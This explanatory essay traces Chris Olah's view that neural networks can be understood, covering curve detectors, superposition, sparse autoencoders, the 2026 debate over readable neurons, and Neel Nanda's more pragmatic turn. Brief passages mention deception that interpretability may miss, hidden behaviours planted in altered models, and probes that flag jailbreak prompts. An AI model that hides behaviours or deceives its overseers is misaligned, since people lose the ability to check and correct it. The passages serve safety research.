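# Chris Olah's optimism that neural networks can be understood

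## What does Chris Olah claim, and what evidence did he start from?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, which algorithms the network runs. Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, worked at Google Brain for four years, led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020 and then helped start the AI company Anthropic, according to *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from 2021. He holds that trained networks contain structure that people can find, read and test, much as biologists study an organism nobody designed.

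### Neurons, weights, features and circuits

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and a neuron outputs a single number for each input. In the vision models that Olah first studied, a neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the outputs of the previous layer, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and the result, a, is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and b, which then stay fixed, while activations change with the input. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

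Training sets a neural network's weights automatically. It starts from random values and applies gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. The engineers end up with a working program but no source code. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared the weights to a compiled binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs, and the activations to the program's state. Just as a reverse engineer can't understand an instruction without knowing what the memory holds, a researcher can't understand a weight in the middle of a network without knowing what the neurons it connects respond to.

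That is why Olah starts with features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. Often a single neuron represents a feature, but sometimes a direction does, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer. If the neurons' activations are a₁, a₂, … and the direction's fixed coefficients are v₁, v₂, …, the strength of the feature is v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, one neuron that responds to cars has positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of its field of view and from a wheel detector in the lower part, so its weights roughly describe a car as windows above wheels.

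Olah told the same audience that he had no compelling definition of a feature. He did not want to define features as properties humans understand, because a network might have concepts that people lack. He believes "in my heart" that a feature is a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but he admitted that he could not make this precise.

### The three claims

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out the position in three claims:

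1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the universality hypothesis.

Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of these survive in modern biology: that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block. The other, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. They thought it worth stating a strong version of a belief even at that risk.

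The first claim was already disputed. Textbooks described networks as building up a hierarchy of meaningful features, but sceptics argued that networks relied mainly on texture and local patterns, and that researchers had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. Olah and his colleagues replied that thousands of hours of studying individual neurons had persuaded them that the typical neuron, or in some cases the typical direction, is understandable. Outsiders can't check that experience, but they can check the case of a small family of neurons that respond to curves.

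### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that was state of the art in 2015. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one by one, according to Distill, the online journal that Olah co-founded and that published this work. Ten neurons in a layer called 3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Training rewarded the network only for naming what was in a photograph, not for detecting curves.

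Curves made a good test case because they sit between features that everyone accepted, such as edges, and features that many doubted, such as ears and faces. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues ran the detailed experiments in *Curve Detectors* (2020).

Four of the arguments concern what makes the neurons fire. The researchers started from random noise and altered the pixels step by step to maximise a neuron's activation, a technique called feature visualization. They got curves every time, even when they set the procedure to favour varied images. Since the procedure adds only what increases the activation, this is evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire and don't just correlate with their firing. The researchers also studied photographs that excited the neurons. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand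 as curve, imperfect curve, unrelated or opposing curve, without seeing the activations, and the labels separated cleanly by how strongly one of the neurons had fired. Then the team drew artificial curves, the best of which drove the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average, while straight lines and sharp corners did not excite them strongly. Finally, when they rotated a photograph, the activation of one detector fell as that of its neighbour in the family rose.

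The results of the photograph test are less clear than the rest. Strong firing was very rare, and the neuron fired weakly or not at all for most of the images labelled as curves. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They preferred to weight each image by how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55%, a small majority, so the behavioural evidence alone would leave room for doubt. They also found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve moved the detectors' activation by several standard deviations.

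The other three arguments come from the weights, and they are what set this work apart from ordinary neuroscience. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same neuron at every position in the image. The link between an earlier neuron and a later one is therefore a grid of weights, one for each relative position. For the curve detectors the grid is 5×5, and the earlier neuron's contribution to the later one at position (x, y) is

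Σ W(i, j) · e(x + i, y + j), with i and j each running from −2 to 2

where e is the earlier neuron's activation and W the grid. The earlier layer already contains simpler curve detectors. When Olah and colleagues plotted the grid between an early detector and a later one of the same orientation, the large positive weights lay along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. In words, the later neuron fires when the early detector has fired at each point along an arc. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so a curve bending the wrong way suppresses the neuron. Going from one member of the family to the next, the pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation. Olah told 80,000 Hours that this symmetry made the curve circuits about 50 times simpler to describe.

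As expected, the next layer uses the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. The remaining argument, and the most demanding, is that researchers who have understood the algorithm should be able to write it themselves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used what they had learned from InceptionV1's weights to build a network from scratch, then compared the two networks' curve neurons on drawn curves. The handmade neurons approximated InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations.

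This result is much stronger than a plausible story about what a neuron does, because a wrong account of the algorithm would be unlikely to yield working weights. However, the handmade neurons only approximate the originals, and because the comparison used drawn curves, it can't rule out a rare second function that shows up only in photographs. Olah and colleagues acknowledged these limits and added that many smaller weights in the circuit have no known role. The work was also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months, although they said they had grasped the basics at first glance.

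The evidence is weaker higher up in the network. Olah and colleagues described a circuit spanning four layers with two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron combines them to detect heads facing either way. The find is striking because the network could have simply detected a jumble of fur, eyes and snout. But in 2020 they were still planning to edit the weights to test whether the circuit behaved as described. Many neurons in InceptionV1 also have no clear interpretation. Some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

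### A feature nobody expected, and the case for universality

The neurons described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) help answer the objection that researchers find curve detectors because they look for them. The paper acknowledges that curve detectors are not very surprising, since biologists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals. But Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had never heard anyone predict high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond when one side of their field of view contains fine, busy texture (high frequency) and the other side is smooth (low frequency), a pattern that often marks the boundary of an object in front of a blurred background. His team was confused by them at first but found them simple in retrospect.

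High-low frequency detectors also matter for universality. Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature in animals that an artificial network had led researchers to would be extremely strong evidence, and that some neuroscientists had suggested these detectors as a candidate. In 2024, Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that follow-up work had found them in rats or mice.

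Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, provide a way to check how good the match is. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice and found many whose field of view has two parts, one that prefers a fixed pattern and one that responds to a texture even when it shifts. In 77% of a random sample of 1,200 neurons, the texture part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part, and the division between the parts tended to line up with the edges of objects. This is close to what Olah's team had described in InceptionV1, but their account doesn't include a texture that can shift on one side only. Ding and Tran's team also ran the frequency tests on an artificial network fitted to the mouse recordings, which makes the results a little weaker as independent evidence about brains. But when they showed the live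 mice images synthesised with that network, the neurons responded nearly as strongly as predicted.

Olah and colleagues started with what they called anecdotal evidence that different artificial networks learn the same features. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four vision models with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), and saw a couple of such low-level features again in models trained on photographs of places instead of objects. The usual evidence is that neurons in different networks have correlated activations. They explained that this doesn't show the neurons detect the same feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would correlate too.

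A year later Olah made a stronger claim, telling 80,000 Hours that different networks were "literally learning the same weights". He agreed that the similarity fades in later layers, where a network trained on places has neurons for the angle of view on a building and none for dogs. By 2024 he was calling the idea that brains and artificial networks converge on the same features his "wild speculation" from a few data points. The evidence best fits the narrower claim that networks which process natural images share their early features. If universality were entirely false, the first two claims could still be true, but researchers would have to study each important model from scratch.

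### Two organisms

Olah often compares neural networks to living things. In 2021 he asked listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast to imagine that an alien organism had landed on Earth and could translate text and recognise images. Biologists would compete to study it. He was arguing that networks deserve similar attention, because they do things that no programmer knows how to write code for, and how they do them is a major scientific question.

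On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, Olah compared a network's architecture to a scaffold and its training objective to a light, with circuits growing on the scaffold towards the light. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits him with saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Because networks grow this way, even their makers don't know in advance what is inside them. This supports Olah's view that researchers should look at what is there instead of searching for what they expect. One reason he gives is his surprise that about 5% of the last layer of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, concerned geography.

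Neither comparison shows that anyone will succeed. We might not be able to understand an alien organism, and things that grow are often disorganized inside. Support for the claim that networks can be understood has to come from the circuits and, to a lesser degree, from a practical point Olah makes when people bring up the slow progress of neuroscience. A neuroscientist records a few neurons for a limited time, while someone studying an artificial network can read every activation and weight, repeat any experiment, and give a colleague an exact copy of the network.

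### What counts as understanding, and how sure he is

Some researchers want to judge an explanation of a network by a benchmark score, and others by asking users whether it helped them. Olah and colleagues proposed treating interpretability as a natural science, which would judge a statement about the network by whether it is true and whether an experiment could show it to be false. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. If the circuit is small enough, they can work out the prediction mathematically.

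The drawback of studying small circuits is that a statement about ten curve neurons helps very little in predicting what a whole model will do. In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, but they had not demonstrated this. In his 2023 talk, Olah described the task as lying between trivial and impossible, and guessed that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the large, complicated program at the core of the Linux operating system.

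His best-known statement of confidence is from the 80,000 Hours interview. Asked which sceptical arguments troubled him, he said the one about the size of modern models scared him most. He was still relatively optimistic, which he said might mean "greater than 50%", and added that he was "probably slightly delusionally optimistic about it". The figure refers to whether the approach can cope with scale. It isn't his probability that the three claims are true, much less that people will completely understand some future model.

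He has also defended working on a hypothesis harder than the evidence strictly warrants. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he repeated a colleague's example that the engineers who developed early combustion engines believed heat was a fluid called caloric, yet their engines still ran. He argued that society benefits when some people are almost irrationally committed to testing an idea to its limit, because everyone then learns something even if the idea fails. This gives him a reason to continue his research, but doesn't give others a reason to share his optimism. He seems to agree, since he told 80,000 Hours that he wanted many different research agendas so that nobody would have to count on his.

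## Do networks stay readable as they grow?

The curve circuits were tiny next to the models that companies were already running in 2021. That year Olah told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit researchers had carefully understood probably had 50,000 parameters (the weights and other numbers that training sets), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, the gap is

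175,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 3,500,000

If the 50-fold reduction from symmetry in the curve circuits applied everywhere, the factor would fall to 70,000. That assumption is generous, because nobody has shown that most of a language model contains such regular repetition. Some models now have trillions of parameters, which makes the factor several times larger.

### Olah's replies

Olah had several reasons to think researchers could close the gap. He expected large models to be easier to understand in some ways, because better models seemed to have clearer features. He thought researchers would find more recurring motifs like the rotating curve circuits, each of which might reduce the work by an order of magnitude. He also hoped they would find larger structures, comparable to tissues or organs, because a doctor can explain what a heart does without following every cell. If the stakes were high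 enough, society could pay a great many people to audit a model by hand. His fallback, which he liked less, was to automate the work.

Most of these were hopes about future research, but the expectation of clearer features was a prediction about the networks themselves. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), a post based on long discussions with Olah but presented as Hubinger's interpretation. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are messy because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper until the models reach about human level. Beyond that, Olah expected "still crisp but now quite alien concepts", which people would find harder to understand. Hubinger added that people might be able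 to understand them with AI assistance.

Hubinger's evidence was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. Two vision models are weak evidence for a curve that extends to human-level AI and beyond.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

InceptionV1 was itself a problem for the prediction, because its deeper layers had many polysemantic neurons. The most famous one responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make it hard to read an algorithm from the weights. A weight between two neurons with one meaning each has one interpretation, but if each neuron has five meanings, the weight could stand for any of 25 connections, and its value alone isn't enough to tell which of them matter.

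In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues suggested why a network might end up this way. They had found a neuron that detected cars, and in the next layer its signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and thought it let the network use fewer neurons. Since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, later layers could usually distinguish the two.

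Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a post on a popular blog, has a simple illustration with three neurons. The first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". More generally, a layer with n neurons has room for only n directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular when n is large. Suppose that feature i has strength xᵢ and lies along a direction vᵢ of length 1. If the layer's activations a are the sum of all its features, then measuring feature i gives

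vᵢ · a = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summing over every other feature j

The sum on the right is interference. It stays small if few features are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular. Anthropic trained a toy network in which two neurons held five features, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds a false reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, to each neighbour. The network can suppress a small error like this by subtracting a constant and replacing negative totals with zero. Astral Codex Ten's post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains Anthropic's description of the two-neuron network as simulating a five-neuron one.

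If large models work like this, studying their neurons one by one is hopeless, and researchers have to separate the features first.

### How sparse autoencoders separate features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to do this separation:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record a layer's activations at each token (a word or part of a word). Each record is a list of numbers, x.
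2. An encoder converts x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ).
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original from those strengths, x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature.
4. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise |x − x̂|² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.
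5. People, or another AI model, read the passages where a feature is strongest and propose a label. They can test the label by raising or lowering the feature while the model runs.

In 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A year later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers amplified it enough, the model described itself as the bridge.

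These results showed that the method could work on more than toy models, but the lists of features it produced were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations with those rebuilt by one of the best autoencoders usually made it predict text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. The autoencoder evidently failed to capture much of what made the model good at predicting text.

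### Tracing a model's steps

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, including Olah, studied this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, built from 30 million sparse features, then graphed, for one prompt at a time, which features had activated which others.

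For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin". When the researchers tested this explanation by replacing the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as the explanation predicted. They ran this test on a product that people were using. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words became active before it began the second line.

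However, the researchers got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. Some of the computation is left in error terms, which represent whatever the substitute network failed to reproduce. The method also took attention patterns as given, so it didn't explain why the model draws on some earlier tokens rather than others. A person could need hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

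### The car circuit, revisited

All this work assumed that networks are tangled. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly aren't. He now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, and had found the car circuit with Olah in 2019. It was the only example of its kind they published, and he has never seen another. He now believes he and Olah misread it. If the network had stored the car signal among dog neurons, something later in the network should recover the signal from that combination, and he found that nothing does.

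*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告* (2026), Gao Yunyi's article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone about the essay, describes what the neurons respond to instead. After tracing the circuit and cutting connections, Cammarata's team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and have symmetrical sides, such as cars and dogs. The neuron for cats and cars turned out to detect V shapes, including a fox's face and the jets of a fireboat, while round shapes inhibit it. Dogs had dominated the synthetic images because InceptionV1's training set contained so many dogs.

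This correction also matters for the older evidence, because feature visualization, one of the techniques that supported the curve detectors, had misled skilled researchers deeper in the same network. They could check the pictures of curve detectors against the weights and build a working copy of the detectors by hand, but they had no such check for the car circuit.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer interpretable, but he found 99–100% of those in the new version's last layer easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. Smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. In a harsher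 test that Gao describes, the team cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still readable, but each covered more. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced detectors for separate angles.

These results support Olah's belief that better models have clearer features, but not the reason Hubinger reported for it. Lack of capacity made concepts broader rather than more confused, and features became clearer when the architecture improved but the size stayed the same. The results are also evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's messy layers. However, "easily interpretable" is a judgement by people who hoped to find meaning, and a vision model is much easier to interpret than a large language model.

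### Reading the neurons of language models

Cammarata has done a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Its neurons can output positive or negative numbers, so he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In a 2023 study of an older model, an automated OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

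The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single meaning. Weak activations tend to add related meanings, so a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one meaning. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises against putting much weight on any single score.

He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a developing neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron began with "iy", grew to include "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But a person can connect almost any two concepts in a few steps, so an explanation like this could be a story made up afterwards. To test it, researchers need to watch the neuron during training, as Cammarata did with some neurons,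 or use the explanation to predict something new.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran tests of the second kind in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper from Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's loss (its error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drove each neuron and what used its output, and grouped its activity by role. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

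AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A second model used the descriptions to tell passages where a neuron fired from random text, and was right 95% of the time. That comparison is fairly easy, since random text is usually about something else. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text. These tests are far better evidence than a plausible label. But they work best when a neuron fires strongly, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

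Support has also come from outside Goodfire. In January 2026, before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fires for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the same word, "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

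### Objections

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. A pseudonymous researcher or group, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting how many neurons each had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has so many more neurons that the number it needs rose about twentyfold. The number rose in the other three families of dense models (those without separate experts) too:

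| Family | Smallest to largest model, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The trend is partly good news for Olah, since Gemma 3 needed only about 20 times as many neurons for 100 times as many parameters. But the explanation of a single token can become far too long to read even if each neuron stays readable. At one neuron per second, reading 286,000 of them would take 79 hours. inneratom-ai also found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models look selective largely because the model has already sorted the tokens before they reach the neurons. It hasn't repeated that check on the model Goodfire tested, where the sorting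 depends less on the token.

Another concern is the choice of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which documents Goodfire used and whether its explanations would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that a model must learn on the spot. Those inputs matter because interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet. An average loss can't rule out dangerous behaviour, because a rare enough behaviour could depend entirely on the weak activations that the researchers removed and barely affect the 2.9%.

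Even if neurons are readable, there may be superposition elsewhere in the network. In a language model, each layer adds its results to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, which later layers read. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to share space in the stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Linsefors doesn't expect them to share neurons, because the interference would create too much noise. If that is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but researchers would still need a way to separate the features in the stream.

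### Does reading the neurons explain the model?

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's work interesting but said that approximating what each neuron does isn't the same as understanding how the whole network works, according to 商傳媒's *前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on The Atlantic. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings is understood, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026).

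The work is more than "a hunch" now that Tigges and colleagues have published their tests. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. One is the share of neurons with a recognisable job, while the other is a judgement about how much of the model's working anyone can explain. Researchers have no agreed unit for the latter.

Nanda's distinction seems right. To explain why a model gave dishonest advice, for example, someone would need to know how thousands of neurons combined, what information attention brought in from earlier in the conversation, and which of these made the difference. Descriptions of the neurons make that investigation easier to start, and they can already be useful without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover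 hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered. But explaining the whole model would take something like the tissues and organs that Olah hoped for in 2021, so that people could reason about a few large parts instead of hundreds of thousands of small ones.

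## Why do Neel Nanda and others doubt that frontier models can be fully understood?

Nanda, who criticized Cammarata's essay, once shared Olah's hopes. He told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that when he entered the field, he had always heard that networks were inscrutable black boxes. Olah's work on curve detectors and similar neurons made it seem plausible to him that people could understand networks fully, or at least get very far. After working for Olah at Anthropic, Nanda produced one of the field's most complete explanations of a trained network.

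### An algorithm in the weights

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. The total wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 minus 113). The network had one layer with 512 neurons and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

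Nobody had told the network how to add. When Nanda studied its weights, he found that it treats numbers as rotations around a circle. For a chosen frequency k, each number n corresponds to an angle of 360° × k × n ÷ 113. If A, B and C are the angles for the inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The first weights convert a and b into the sines and cosines of A and B.
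2. The attention and neurons combine these, using cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and the matching formula for the sine.
3. The output weights give each possible answer a score of cos(A + B − C), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

Take 100 + 50 with k = 1. The angles are 318.6° and 159.3°, so

cos(A + B) ≈ 0.75 × (−0.94) − (−0.66) × 0.35 ≈ −0.47

The sine comes to 0.88, and the only angle with that sine and cosine is 117.9°, the angle for 37. So 37 gets a score of 1, but 38 gets 0.998, which is too close to tell apart reliably. The network widens the gap by adding the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, 37 then scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

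Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. They replaced the activations of 433 neurons with values from trigonometric formulas, which raised the network's loss by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, but removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. They also found that the algorithm developed gradually while performance on unseen pairs still looked flat. That performance improved suddenly only later, as the network lost its memorised answers.

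Nanda offered the result as evidence that understanding a network's algorithm is possible, at least in principle. The replacements make that evidence strong, as the handmade neurons did for the curve detectors. But the network did one job with one circuit, and analyzing it still took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues wrote that larger models would probably require automated methods. Toy networks can also mislead researchers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that in a later paper on a toy model he found what looked like really good evidence for his hypothesis, but follow-up work showed that some of it was wrong.

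### What changed Nanda's mind

By 2025, Nanda described his path as "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". He still thought it had been right to test the ambitious version, but said it hadn't worked out very well.

Nanda kept Olah's comparison with biology. Training pushes a network towards better performance, much as evolution pushes organisms towards survival, and neither process selects for structures that people can understand. But for Nanda, the comparison also implies a limit on how much we can understand. Biologists have learned a great deal about organisms without understanding any of them completely, and he allows that a network's structure may be "too complex for us to ever fully understand".

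One reason is that models do many things at once. When a model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it looks up the fact, but Nanda expects other processes to push it towards "basketball" too. The word "Jordan" alone makes that answer more likely, and so does the fact that basketball is a common sport. Another process keeps the answer in English. A full explanation would have to include every such influence, however slight. Nanda compared this to knowing that a man is speaking 1% faster than normal because he slept half an hour less.

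Another reason is that several explanations can fit the same experiment. Nanda's example is a well-known paper from David Bau's research group, which edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked for directions to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have changed a stored fact. But the edit may have added a very strong new record and left the old one in place. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". So when a test that changes a model's internals comes out as predicted, as in the Texas and California experiment on Claude, the result supports the explanation but doesn't rule out every other one.

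Nanda therefore doubts that interpretability can ever guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, since the deception could be in a part researchers haven't understood. He doesn't expect any other method to guarantee this either. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised the more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

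Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare the results with. The team decided that if the method was a big step forward, it should help with some practical task. It chose detecting harmful requests from users.

The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one chosen property. The probe's score, like a feature's strength, is a weighted sum of activations.

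To train a probe, people label some prompts as harmful and others as harmless, and training finds the weights that best separate them. Probes are much older than mechanistic interpretability and take very little compute to run.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Nanda's team, reported the comparison in March 2025. They trained the classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of the test prompts contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, instructions that trick a model into complying. Others only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction. The team expected a classifier that used a few readable features to do better on new prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

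Instead, the linear probe did better on the new prompts. It scored 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training set. One using about 20 features could, and it did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the probe on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts, so the autoencoder had lost some relevant information.

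Smith and colleagues pointed out that the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. An autoencoder feature for question marks had led them to realise that only the harmless examples contained questions, and removing this and other clues from the data helped the linear probe as well. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had wanted autoencoders to win, but in an accompanying post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they wrote that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until they were compared with a strong simple method.

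These results count against autoencoders more than against Olah's view of networks. The probe's success fits his claim that features correspond to directions, since a single direction was enough to separate harmful from harmless prompts. But Smith and colleagues thought the probe might be combining many concepts, so its success doesn't prove the claim. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are already readable, autoencoders may also have been the wrong place to look for features. Probes don't offer a route to full understanding either, because researchers have to know what they are looking for and label examples of it, and a successful probe doesn't show how the model uses the information.

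### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would instead work on specific safety problems and judge methods by whether they helped solve them.

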